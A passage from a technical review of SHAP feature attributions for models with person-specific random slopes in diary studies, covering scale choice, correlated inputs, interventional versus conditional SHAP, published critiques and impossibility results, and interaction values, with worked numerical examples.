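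They warn that these values are not regression coefficients of the original measurements, and that the slopes depend on the scale and orientation of the hidden coordinates. If a second encoder produces the same coordinate with its sign reversed, the slope and the SHAP value both change sign and their product stays the same. If the second encoder mixes the coordinates, the product for each coordinate changes, and only the sum over all of them is stable. The "leading coordinate" of one trained encoder may therefore have no counterpart in another. The leading coordinate's share of the variation in slope-weighted contributions also depends on how the slopes are calculated. It is 52.7% with the average difference and 37.1% when the slopes vary with the patient's position, although the order of the coordinates stays the same.

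### Probabilities and counts

The formulas so far assume that effects add up on the scale of the model's output, as they do for log-odds, but readers prefer probabilities. *Linked shrinkage* states that its formula holds for logistic regression only on the scale of the linear predictor, and Behrens and colleagues note that other link functions would need a further transformation of their outcome summaries. On the probability scale, a random intercept changes the attributions of every input, even if nobody has a random slope.

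Let a model predict whether a day will be good, with a slope of 0.5 log-odds per hour of sleep for everyone. Two participants, Eva and Finn, differ only in their intercepts. After a six-hour night, Eva's log-odds are 0, a probability of 50%, and Finn's are 3, a probability of 95%. The attribution of an eight-hour night, against a six-hour baseline and with the person held fixed, is:

| | Log-odds | Probability |
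|---|---|---|
| Eva | +1.0 | +0.23 |
| Finn | +1.0 | +0.03 |

Eva's attribution is about eight times Finn's on the probability scale, because Finn's probability has little room to rise. This is true of the predictions and may be what matters for deciding whom to help, but it isn't evidence that Eva has a larger random slope for sleep, because this model has no random slopes. Treating the identifier as an input narrows the gap. With Eva and Finn as the only participants, sleep then gets +0.18 for her and +0.08 for him. To compare people's slopes, an analyst should compute SHAP values on the log-odds scale and convert predictions to probabilities separately.

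Explaining the shared part does not avoid the problem here. Setting both intercepts to their average gives log-odds of 1.5 after six hours, a probability of 82%. The average of Eva's and Finn's actual probabilities is 73%, so the two baselines differ by nine percentage points before any input changes.

For counts, such as the number of panic attacks in a week, models generally use a logarithmic link, which TabMixNN also supports. If the person is held fixed in the SHAP calculation, a random intercept then multiplies all of that person's attributions on the count scale by the same factor. For example, two people with the same slopes and inputs but intercepts 0.7 apart get attributions that differ by a factor of about two for every input on every day.

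## Proofs and counterexamples: correlated inputs

The inputs in a diary study rarely vary independently. People who exercise more may also sleep longer, and phone sensors often record the same behaviour in several ways. When inputs are correlated, interventional and conditional SHAP can give different attributions for the same prediction, and researchers disagree about which to use.

### An input that the model ignores

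Suppose a model receives two inputs, a night's sleep $x_1$ and the previous day's exercise $x_2$, but uses only the first, so $f = x_1$. Both inputs are measured in standard deviations from their means and follow a normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.9. Today both equal 1, so the prediction is 1 and the baseline is 0.

| Known inputs | Interventional $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
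| None | 0 | 0 |
| Sleep | 1 | 1 |
| Exercise | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only in the third row. If we know only the exercise, interventional SHAP fills in average sleep, which is 0, and conditional SHAP fills in the sleep we would expect after that much exercise, which is 0.9. Interventional SHAP therefore attributes 1 to sleep and 0 to exercise. With conditional SHAP, sleep adds 1 if it becomes known first and 0.1 if second, so its attribution is the average, 0.55. Exercise gets the remaining 0.45, although changing it would never change the prediction.

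Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, prove the same point with two binary inputs that always agree. The model ignores one of them, but that input still gets a conditional SHAP value of +0.25 when both are 1 and −0.25 when both are 0. The rule that a player who contributes nothing receives nothing still holds, because it applies to the value function rather than the model. Learning the ignored input's value changes the conditional value function, so the input counts as contributing.

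The effect also appears in real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to survey data from 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left body mass index out of the model. When they added it to the list of inputs to explain, conditional SHAP gave it a share of the credit and reduced the shares of the others. They consider this useful when, for example, a bank removes a sensitive characteristic from its model but keeps close substitutes, because conditional SHAP can reveal the model's indirect dependence on that characteristic.

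For random slopes, the more serious problem is that one input's slope affects another input's attribution. Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, derive a general formula for linear models with normally distributed inputs. For two inputs with slopes $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ and correlation $\rho$, it reduces to

$$\phi_1 = \beta_1 x_1 + \frac{\rho}{2}\,(\beta_2 x_1 - \beta_1 x_2)$$

The first term is the interventional SHAP value, and the second contains the slope of the other input. In a model with random slopes, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the person's own slopes. If two people's predicted mood does not respond to sleep, and their slopes for exercise are 1 and −1, then on a day when both inputs equal 1, conditional SHAP gives sleep +0.45 for the first person and −0.45 for the second. A reader who took these values as evidence about sleep would wrongly conclude that the two people respond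 to it in opposite ways.

### Predictions for days that never happen

Interventional SHAP avoids this mixing of slopes, but it runs the model on combinations of inputs that do not occur. In the example, exercise on days before nights with a sleep value of 1 has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.44. Interventional SHAP combines that sleep value with exercise from any day in the dataset. In about 36% of these combinations, exercise is more than three standard deviations from that mean, compared with 0.3% of real days.

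This does no harm when $f = x_1$, because the formula is the same everywhere. A neural network may not follow the same formula everywhere, since training adjusts its output only where there are data. For example, a network could compute $x_1$ but add 5 whenever $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$ by more than 2. That happens on about four days in a million, so an ordinary test set would almost certainly miss it, but it changes the interventional attributions for our day from 1 and 0 to 1.39 and −0.39. These attributions are faithful to the network, but they partly describe its behaviour on days that almost never occur.

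Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, produced such a case deliberately. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when only the person's sex changed. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of people. Its average interventional SHAP value for sex was zero, while its conditional values stayed similar to the original's. Its decisions were almost as unequal as before because it could still use information about sex contained in other inputs.

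In a second experiment, Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 rows of 20 inputs. In 99% of rows, all the inputs were noisy readings of the same hidden value, and in the remaining 1% the first five showed the opposite value. An algorithm identified every unusual row. An explanation counted as wrong if those five inputs did not have the five largest SHAP values. Interventional SHAP was wrong for a quarter of the unusual rows at the lowest noise level and for two-thirds at the highest. Conditional SHAP did far better, but it used the exact distribution of the inputs, which no analyst of real data has.

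With random slopes, the problem can be worse for some people than for others. If the analyst holds Carla fixed and draws the missing values from everybody's days, her version of the network is run on days unlike any she has had. If she has personal parameters in the hidden layers, as in the model of Wörtwein and colleagues, only her own diary and the penalty constrain them. Drawing from her own days helps, but it still separates inputs that go together in her life. Impossible combinations are almost certain when the analyst computes one input from others, such as a weekly sleep average used alongside last night's sleep.

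### Which version is right

Janzing and colleagues argue for interventional SHAP by distinguishing a person's characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. Exercise and sleep may affect each other or share a cause, but changing the number entered for exercise doesn't change the number entered for sleep, and the output depends only on the numbers entered. To measure an input's effect on the output, we should therefore set that input and let the others vary as they normally would. In the notation of causal inference, the expected output is then $\mathbb{E}[f \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$, which equals the interventional value function. Calculating it requires no knowledge of causes outside the program. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's "approximation" is the correct formula to use, rather than the one it approximated.

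*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) takes the opposite view, that $v(S)$ should be the best estimate of the prediction given only the inputs in $S$. The conditional average is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error. In simulations with three normally distributed inputs and a linear model, the paper's conditional methods were more accurate than ordinary KernelSHAP once the correlation exceeded 0.05. With ten skewed inputs and a model made of step functions, the best of these methods reduced the mean absolute error from 1.18 to 0.20.

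Janzing and colleagues also ran simulations, which favoured interventional SHAP. Their results do not conflict with those of Aas and colleagues, because Janzing and colleagues measured the distance from exact interventional SHAP values and Aas and colleagues measured it from exact conditional ones. The simulations test how well software computes each quantity, but cannot establish which quantity should be preferred.

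An experiment by Frye and colleagues provides a better argument for conditional SHAP. They predicted whether people had used LSD based on their use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of inputs and calculated how much each input improved accuracy on average. The results agreed with the conditional SHAP values of a single model trained on all ten inputs. Conditional SHAP can therefore show which inputs carry information about an outcome without retraining. However, the comparison used averages over many people, so it is weak evidence about any one person's values.

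Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the purpose, and illustrate this with two experiments. In the first, a logistic regression predicted whether borrowers would default. For each borrower, they replaced up to ten inputs with their means, starting with the input with the largest SHAP value. The predicted risk fell much faster when interventional SHAP determined the order. This follows from the algebra, because replacing an input with its mean in a linear model subtracts exactly that input's interventional SHAP value from the log-odds. The experiment also assumes that borrowers can change one input without affecting the rest, which may be impossible in practice.

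The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional SHAP. But interventional SHAP did about as well with an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight across correlated inputs. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

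*True to the Model or True to the Data?* thus recommends interventional SHAP for explaining a model and conditional SHAP for studying relationships in data, and *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) repeats this advice. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option. It lets a change in one input affect the others according to a causal diagram, and it separates direct from indirect effects. In our example, if exercise improves sleep, exercise gets 0.45, all of it indirect. If sleep affects exercise, or if something else affects both, exercise gets zero. The correlation is 0.9 in every case, so the analyst cannot determine which diagram to use from the diary alone.

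Interventional SHAP with the person held fixed is the better choice for finding out how a fitted model responds to one person's sleep, because in a linear model no other slope enters the attribution. Conditional SHAP measures how much we learn about today's prediction from knowing last night's sleep. That can be useful for deciding which sensors to keep, but it's a poor guide to the person's slope.

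### Objections to both versions

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP a "catch-22" in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Interventional SHAP depends on how the model behaves where it has learned little, while conditional SHAP requires a model of how all the inputs relate to one another, which may need as much care as the prediction model.

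They also prove that conditional SHAP values depend on how many redundant inputs the analyst lists. Suppose the diary app stores exercise twice, once in minutes and once in hours. In our example, this lowers sleep's attribution from 0.55 to 0.40 and gives each copy of exercise 0.30. The two copies together get 0.60, even though the model uses only sleep. With nine copies, sleep would get only 0.19. The model and the information in the data are the same in every case. One response is to give all the credit to whichever input comes first in a causal order, but Kumar and colleagues object that the attributions then depend heavily on the analyst's causal assumptions.

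Some of their objections apply even when inputs are independent. If a model multiplies several inputs that each average zero, SHAP gives each input an equal share of the prediction, regardless of its size. For a prediction of 0.5 × 1 × 10 = 5, each input gets 1.67. They trace this to the additivity of Shapley values, which suits linear models but has no obvious justification for other models.

Kumar and colleagues also give a simpler version of Carla's eight-hour night, which had a positive attribution although more sleep would have lowered her prediction. In the model $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, with $x$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, someone with $x = 1$ has a SHAP value of +2 but already has the highest possible score, so increasing $x$ would lower it. SHAP's baseline, the average prediction, can also mislead, because people usually want to know why one thing happened and not another,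 and the average may be an outcome that nobody could have.

Critics also cite research on how people use SHAP explanations. Kaur and colleagues found that many data scientists misunderstood SHAP plots and still used them to decide whether a model was ready for use. Weerts and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP values helped people judge whether a prediction was correct. These studies are more about how people interpret SHAP values than about the method itself, and better training might help. The proofs are harder to dismiss, but they leave room for exceptions, and Kumar and colleagues accept SHAP in narrow settings where its meaning is clear. A linear model with random slopes is such a setting if the analyst uses interventional SHAP and holds the person fixed. Each feature's SHAP value is then the person's slope for that feature times the difference between the feature's value and its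 background average.

Kwon and Zou show that even exact conditional SHAP values can rank two inputs in the wrong order. They call an input more influential if knowing it alone gives a better estimate of the prediction. Suppose the model is $1.5x_1 + x_2$, the inputs have a correlation of 0.6, and on one day $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -2$. The prediction is −0.5. We would expect 2.1 if we knew only $x_1$, an error of 2.6, and −3.8 if we knew only $x_2$, an error of 3.3. The first input is therefore more influential, but the SHAP values are 2.7 and −3.2, which make the second look more important.

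Such errors become more common as the correlation rises. For this model, the formulas imply a wrong order on about 2.5% of days at a correlation of 0.2 and 9% at 0.6, but never with independent inputs. The errors occur when the two inputs, which usually move together, point in opposite directions. Those may be the days a person most wants explained.

Ordinary SHAP averages an input's contributions, giving equal weight to each number of inputs already known. Kwon and Zou's alternative, WeightedSHAP, chooses the weights so that the top-ranked inputs recover the prediction as quickly as possible. In a simulation with 100 inputs and a correlation of 0.6, it reduced the total recovery error from 1.65 to 0.77. However, its attributions do not add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, and they were harder to estimate accurately. WeightedSHAP is better suited to choosing a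 short list of inputs than to measuring how strongly a person responds to one of them.

### Whose correlation?

Repeated measurements create another difficulty for conditional SHAP, because the same two inputs can be correlated differently between people and within each person. People who exercise a lot may sleep longer than people who don't, while any one of them sleeps less after a late workout. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 between people's averages but −0.5 across the days of one participant, Grace. Her averages match the group's, and we now measure both inputs in standard deviations of her own daily values. The model is still $f = x_1$, and today both inputs again equal 1.

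If we know only that Grace exercised more than usual, we now expect her to have slept less, so the conditional prediction is −0.5. Exercise lowers the prediction by 0.5 if we learn it first and changes nothing if we learn it second, so its attribution is −0.25. Sleep raises the prediction by 1 if we learn it first and by 1.5 if we learn it second, so its attribution is 1.25.

| Correlation used | Sleep | Exercise |
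|---|---|---|
| Between people: 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| All rows together: 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Grace's own days: −0.5 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| None (interventional) | 1 | 0 |

The second row shows what an analyst would get by giving the software one table with every participant's days. If everyone has the same within-person correlation and both inputs have the same share $w$ of their variance between people, the correlation over all rows is $0.9w - 0.5(1-w)$. This is 0.2 when $w = 0.5$ and zero when $w \approx 0.36$. In the second case, an analyst who checked for correlated inputs would find none and conclude that the two versions of SHAP agree, although they disagree for every participant.

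*Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) explains that the covariance matrix of normally distributed inputs fully describes the dependence between them. The first three rows are therefore correct conditional SHAP values for three different covariance matrices. If the analyst holds Grace fixed, her identity is known throughout, so the consistent choice is the correlation across her own days. If the identifier is an input, the calculation needs her own correlation when the identifier is known and the correlation over all rows when it is not.

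In the shapr package, the analyst makes this choice by supplying either Grace's days or everyone's as the training data for the explanation. The baseline is set separately. Jullum and colleagues recommend the mean outcome in the data used to fit the model, which is sensible for independent observations. But if the other values come from Grace's days and the baseline from the whole group, SHAP divides any gap between her mean and the group's equally among the inputs. With four inputs and a gap of two points, each attribution would be off by half a point.

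One person's diary may also be too short to estimate the correlation. If Grace's true correlation is −0.5 and her days are independent, 56 days would typically give a 95% confidence interval from about −0.67 to −0.27. One week would give an interval from about −0.91 to 0.41, so even the sign of the attribution for exercise would be uncertain. Consecutive days usually resemble one another, which makes the real uncertainty larger. A compromise is to subtract each person's mean from every input and estimate one within-person correlation from everyone's deviations. This treats the correlation between exercise and sleep as the same for everyone, which is a strong assumption in a study of individual differences.

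More inputs make the problem harder, since each subset of known inputs needs its own conditional distribution. The shapr package can estimate these distributions by assuming a normal distribution, giving more weight to similar rows, dividing the data with decision trees, or training one neural network for all subsets. Aas and colleagues found that weighting similar rows worked well when no more than about three inputs were known, and that assuming a normal distribution worked better when more were known. They therefore recommend combining the two methods.

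Jullum and colleagues compare methods on real data using a criterion from Frye and colleagues, the average squared difference between the model's prediction and a method's estimate of it from a subset of inputs. In a model of daily bicycle rentals with seven inputs, using decision trees scored clearly better than treating the inputs as independent. The criterion can rank methods, but it does not show how close the best one is to the truth. It also checks the value function rather than the SHAP values, in which errors may partly cancel out.

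With repeated measurements, the analyst should calculate this criterion separately for each person. If we know only Grace's exercise, the average squared error over her days is 0.75 if we use her own correlation, 1 if we ignore correlation, and 1.24 if we use the correlation of 0.2 from all rows. So for Grace, conditional SHAP based on everybody's data is worse than interventional SHAP, even by a criterion designed for conditional SHAP.

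### Models that predict equally well

Correlated inputs also make it hard to determine which model is right. In the earlier data with a correlation of 0.9 between the inputs, the predictions of $f = x_1$ and $f = (x_1 + x_2)/2$ have a correlation of 0.97, and both models predict 1 on our example day. Interventional SHAP attributes 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$ for the first model, and 0.5 to each input for the second.

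If the first model is correct and the outcome includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the two models' mean squared errors are 1 and 1.05. This gap would reach twice its standard error with about 330 observations, but participants in the mood study by Wörtwein and colleagues provided about 56 each. If the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25, the two models have the same expected error, and no amount of data of this kind can show that either is more accurate. Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting points can differ in this way, and each would have interventional SHAP values that are faithful to it.

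Conditional SHAP is more stable here, giving 0.55 and 0.45 for the first model and 0.5 and 0.5 for the second. Frye and colleagues emphasise, as a strength of the method, that two models that agree on all realistic inputs always have the same conditional SHAP values. But the stability comes from dividing credit according to the correlation, so it does not help establish whether sleep or exercise matters for this person.

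Within-person data can sometimes distinguish the two models. On Grace's days, where the correlation is −0.5, the models often make very different predictions, and about 30 days would separate them by the same standard. An analyst who averaged each person's diary into a single row would lose this information. If two inputs also rise and fall together within a person, the ambiguity remains however much people differ from one another.

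When the data cannot separate two inputs, the analyst can report one attribution for both. In our examples, the attributions of sleep and exercise always add up to 1, whichever model, correlation or version of SHAP we use. With only two inputs, this must happen because the attributions sum to the prediction minus the baseline. The same holds when the model has other inputs, provided they are independent of the pair and do not interact with it.

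There are two ways to calculate a group's attribution, and they can give different results. Aas and colleagues compute conditional SHAP values for single inputs and add them up. The shapr package can also treat the group as one player, which reduces the number of subsets to evaluate. In the example with two copies of exercise, adding up the values gives the copies 0.60, while treating them as one player gives 0.45, the same as before the duplication. The second method solves the problem of redundant inputs, but only if the analyst recognises that they are redundant.

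Aas and colleagues form the groups by clustering inputs according to the strength of their rank correlation, ignoring its sign. In a model of mortgage default, they reduced 28 inputs to 12 groups this way. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most according to conditional SHAP lowered it most according to ordinary KernelSHAP. Grouping therefore does not always remove the disagreement between the two versions.

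They advise forming the groups once for the whole dataset, because explanations would be hard to compare if each person had different groups. For repeated measurements, the correlations should be computed from within-person deviations, since a correlation over all rows may be near zero even when the inputs are closely linked within each person. Field researchers lose little by grouping related phone sensors, because nobody needs separate advice about two measures of movement. But a single attribution for sleep and exercise would not help Grace decide whether to skip a late workout to get more sleep.

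## Proofs and counterexamples: interacting inputs

Even when inputs are independent, one number per input can mislead if the inputs interact in the model. Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, give the example $f = x_1 + 2x_2x_3$. The three inputs are independent with mean zero, and each equals 1 in the case we want to explain. The prediction is 3. The baseline is 0, because the product of two independent inputs with mean zero also averages zero.

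| Known inputs | $v$ |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 |
| $x_2$ or $x_3$ | 0 |
| $x_1$ and one of the others | 1 |
| $x_2$ and $x_3$ | 2 |
| All three | 3 |

Input $x_1$ adds 1 whenever it becomes known. Input $x_2$ adds nothing if it becomes known before $x_3$, because the product still averages zero, and adds 2 if it becomes known after $x_3$. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so the SHAP value of $x_2$ is 1. The same holds for $x_3$, so all three inputs have a SHAP value of 1.

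Yet a small increase in $x_2$ or $x_3$ moves the prediction twice as much as the same increase in $x_1$. Setting $x_2$ back to zero would lower the prediction by 2, although its attribution is only 1. The equal split correctly divides the difference between 0 and 3 under Shapley's rule, but it does not show how strongly the prediction responds to an input, or that $x_2$ matters only because $x_3$ is not zero. The model $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ gives the same prediction and the same three attributions, so nobody could use this explanation to tell the two models apart.

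An interaction can also give an input a SHAP value of zero even though the input affects the prediction. Let $f = x_1 - 2x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ is sleep and $x_2$ is the previous day's stress, again independent with means of zero. On a day when both equal 1, sleep gets +1 for its own effect and half of the −2 from the interaction, so its SHAP value is zero. But each additional unit of sleep that day would lower the prediction by one. Holding the person fixed removes the interaction between person and input that a random slope creates, but not the interactions between inputs within that person's model. A network with personal weights on its hidden features will usually have many interactions between inputs.

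### Different models, same attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit that applies even without interactions. In their setup, a user has the attributions for one case and wants to know how the model responds when one input moves by at most $\delta$ from its current value. The user may apply any rule to the attributions to choose between two candidate answers, for example that the prediction rises with the input or that it falls.

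The theorem covers every method with two properties. First, the attributions must add up to the prediction minus the baseline. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input must get the attribution its function would get alone. Interventional SHAP and integrated gradients both have these properties. Integrated gradients adds up the model's slopes along a path from the baseline to the case. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but have not proved one.

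They also make two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary continuously around its current value, with some of the background data outside the interval of width $\delta$ on either side. The second is that the class of possible models includes functions that behave in either candidate way inside the interval and are piecewise linear outside it. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero below a threshold and increase linearly above it, meet this second condition at moderate sizes, but linear models do not.

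A single input can show how the proof works. Suppose that Hugo, another diary participant, slept eight hours, and that half of the background nights lasted eight hours and half six. The attribution for sleep is then half the difference between the predictions for eight and for six hours. Networks A and B both predict a mood of 4 after six hours and 6 after eight, so the attribution is +1 in both. But between 7.5 and 8.5 hours, A's prediction rises by 0.5 points per hour and B's falls by 0.5, so another half-hour of sleep would raise Hugo's predicted mood in A and lower it in B. Conversely, if A predicted 8 after six hours, its attribution for sleep would be −1, although its response around eight hours would stay the same.

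"No better than random guessing" has a precise meaning here. Suppose the user wants to detect falling predictions. Sensitivity is the probability of answering "falling" when the prediction falls, and specificity is the probability of answering "rising" when it rises, each calculated for the least favourable model in the class. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

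Someone who ignores the attributions and answers "falling" 30% of the time reaches this limit, with a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. The theorem concerns the worst case, so a rule that worked for nearly all trained networks would still fail by this standard. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that readers of SHAP values are wrong half the time.

The theorem implies that the sign of a SHAP value does not determine whether to increase or decrease an input to raise the output, and that a value of zero does not determine whether the output is sensitive to the input at all. SHAP can still be used to divide the output's distance from the baseline among the inputs.

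Bilodeau and colleagues also show that errors can be common in a class of models too simple for the theorem to apply. The models are $ax^n - x$, with $n$ fixed and $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. At $x = 1$, with suitable background data, the attribution and the model's slope have different signs in more than a quarter of the models. For example, if the background values are 0.8 and −0.8, the model $x^2 - x$ has an attribution of −0.64 at $x = 1$, where its slope is +1.

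Their experiments used ordinary neural networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks per dataset and 20 test cases. To find the true answers, they moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and ran the network again. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on both practical questions in almost every experiment. The plain gradient (the model's slope at the test case) and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around that case) did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method did well on images.

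SHAP failed on the question of direction partly because of the rule used to interpret its values. The rule used the sign and size of the attribution but did not divide by the input's distance from its baseline. An attribution's sign depends on which side of the baseline the input lies, so this rule would do no better than chance even for a linear model if values above and below average were equally common. The experiment is good evidence against reading direction directly from a SHAP value, as many people do. It is weaker evidence against methods that take the distance into account, though these would also fail on Hugo's two networks.

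Their alternative is to run the model repeatedly with changed inputs. If the output cannot change faster than the input, $n$ random trial values within a distance $\delta$ will detect an effect of at least $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-(1-2\varepsilon/\delta)^n$. For a 1% change in output from a 5% change in one input, five trials give a probability of 92%. Searching ten inputs jointly takes about 20,000 trials. The SHAP calculations for the tabular data used 100 background observations and 500 subsets of inputs, which can mean 50,000 runs of the model for one case. For testing how one person's prediction responds to one input, the direct check takes fewer runs and is more reliable.

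How much a SHAP explanation tells readers also depends on what they already know about the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions for other cases that the reader could not rule out from the type of model and the prediction alone. They prove that interventional SHAP is never informative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP values for a case depend only on the average prediction and on predictions for cases that share at least one input value with it. In a deep enough tree, the predictions for any finite list of other cases can change without altering that average or those predictions. If the depth is limited, the tree has a limited number of different outputs, and SHAP becomes informative. This definition of informative sets a low standard,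 because ruling out one pattern may be of little use to anyone who wants advice.

These proofs concern trees, but the same reasoning helps with random slopes. If the reader has the shared network $f$ and is missing only one person's slope on raw hours of sleep, a single attribution computed with the person held fixed determines that slope, unless the night's sleep equals the baseline. If weights throughout the network can instead vary by person, models as different as A and B may both be possible.

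### Irrelevant inputs with larger scores

Another criticism is based on logic. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call a set of inputs sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other inputs take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any input from it would break the guarantee. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

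The smallest example, which Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) use in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, has two yes-or-no inputs:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

We want to explain the last row. When $x_1 = 1$, the output is 1 whatever the value of $x_2$, so $x_1$ is sufficient and $x_2$ is irrelevant. If the four rows are equally likely, the average output is 0.75 when neither input is known, 1 when only $x_1$ is known, 1.25 when only $x_2$ is known, and 1 when both are known. Input $x_1$ raises the average by 0.25 if it becomes known first and lowers it by 0.25 if it becomes known second, so its SHAP value is zero. Input $x_2$ raises the average by 0.5 if it becomes known first and leaves it unchanged if it becomes known second, so its SHAP value is 0.25, and SHAP attributes the entire difference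 between the output and the average to the irrelevant input.

The same thing can happen when the output is also yes or no. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) study a function of four such inputs. The output is 1 in the four rows where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, in the row (1, 0, 1, 0) and in the row (0, 1, 1, 1), and 0 in the other ten. For the row (0, 0, 1, 1), the minimal sufficient sets are $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_2, x_4\}$, so $x_3$ is irrelevant. In *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, Marques-Silva (2023) gives the SHAP values of $x_1$ to $x_4$ as −0.125, −0.333, 0.083 and 0. Although $x_4$ is relevant, its value is zero because its effects cancel. For example, learning $x_4$ raises the average output by 1/8 if only $x_1$ is known and lowers it by 1/8 if only $x_2$ is known.

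Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such functions exist for any number of inputs above two or three. Létoffé and colleagues describe continuous functions with the same problem, which answers the objection that truth tables are unlike real models. These existence proofs do not show how often trained networks behave this way.

A defender of SHAP can reply that SHAP and the logical definition measure different things. If we don't know $x_1$, learning that $x_2 = 1$ raises the average output from 0.75 to 1.25, and SHAP counts this increase as a contribution. The logical definition depends only on what guarantees the output once $x_1$ has its current value. Létoffé and colleagues call a score misleading when it disagrees with their definition of relevance, so part of their conclusion follows from that definition.

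The scores also depend on the background. In the two-input table, if $x_2$ were 1 in 90% of the background data instead of half, the SHAP values would be −0.2 for $x_1$ and 0.05 for $x_2$. The relevant input, $x_1$, would then have the larger value in magnitude, but the irrelevant input would still not get zero. The reply therefore explains the disagreement, but the scores can still mislead readers. With the original background, the SHAP values are 0 for $x_1$ and 0.25 for $x_2$, so most readers would expect changing $x_2$ to affect the output and changing $x_1$ to do nothing. In fact, changing $x_1$ from 1 to 0 would move the output from 1 to 1.5, while changing $x_2$ would do nothing.

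The critics trace the problem to the value function. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) sets out properties that a replacement should have, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) builds new scores on one such replacement. These scores keep the Shapley formula but set $v(S)$ to 1 if the inputs in $S$ are sufficient for the prediction, and to 0 otherwise. An input then gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant. In the two-input table, $x_1$ gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. In the function of four inputs, the scores are 1/6, 2/3, 0 and 1/6.

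These corrected scores are of little use for random slopes. They are never negative, so they cannot show whether sleep raises or lowers a person's predicted mood. For numerical outputs, the analyst must also choose how large a change counts as a different prediction. In a linear model where every input alone can move the prediction by more than that threshold, only the full set of inputs is sufficient, so each of the $M$ inputs gets $1/M$ whatever the slopes. Ana, whose predicted mood improves with sleep, and Ben, whose predicted mood worsens, would get identical scores.

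Proving that a set is sufficient is too slow for complex models, so Létoffé and colleagues' software, nuSHAP, checks only a sample of cases. If the sample is a person's own diary, and no other night in it has exactly the same hours of sleep as the night being explained, then fixing the hours of sleep leaves only that night, and sleep passes the check automatically.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the five inputs ranked highest by nuSHAP with the five ranked highest by ordinary SHAP on 11 datasets. The average overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.84 on a small flower dataset to 0 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that the rankings are essentially unrelated, which is too strong for the smallest datasets but fair for most of the others. The comparison shows that the two scores measure different things, but not which one is more useful to a reader.

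### Reporting interactions separately

A more useful remedy keeps the ordinary value function and reports interactions as terms of their own. SHAP interaction values do this for pairs of inputs. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, extend the idea to $n$-Shapley values, which assign a term to every group of up to $n$ inputs. With $n = 1$ they are ordinary SHAP values, and with $n = 2$ they are SHAP interaction values. When $n$ equals the number of inputs, the term for a group $S$ is

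$$f_S = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(L)$$

For a pair of inputs, this is the value when both are known, minus the values when each is known alone, plus the baseline. In Sivill and Flach's example, the pair of $x_2$ and $x_3$ gets $2 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 2$, $x_1$ gets 1, and every other term is zero. The explanation now has the same structure as the model, and there is no need to split the 2 between $x_2$ and $x_3$.

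Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if no interaction in the model involves more than $n$ inputs, the $n$-Shapley values equal the model's own components for the case being explained. This holds for the interventional value function however strongly the inputs are correlated, but for the conditional value function it requires independent inputs. Ordinary SHAP values are therefore exact for models without interactions, including nonlinear ones, and SHAP interaction values are exact for models whose interactions involve at most two inputs. Holding the person fixed also helps, because a joint effect of sleep and exercise that differs between people then involves two inputs instead of three.

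If $n$ is too small, interactions among more inputs end up in the terms for fewer inputs. For example, the model $f = x_1x_2x_3$ contains only a three-way interaction. When the inputs are again independent with mean zero, and all three equal 1 at the point being explained, SHAP interaction values assign 0.5 to each pair and −1/6 to each single input. A reader would see three positive pairwise interactions and three negative main effects that the model does not contain.

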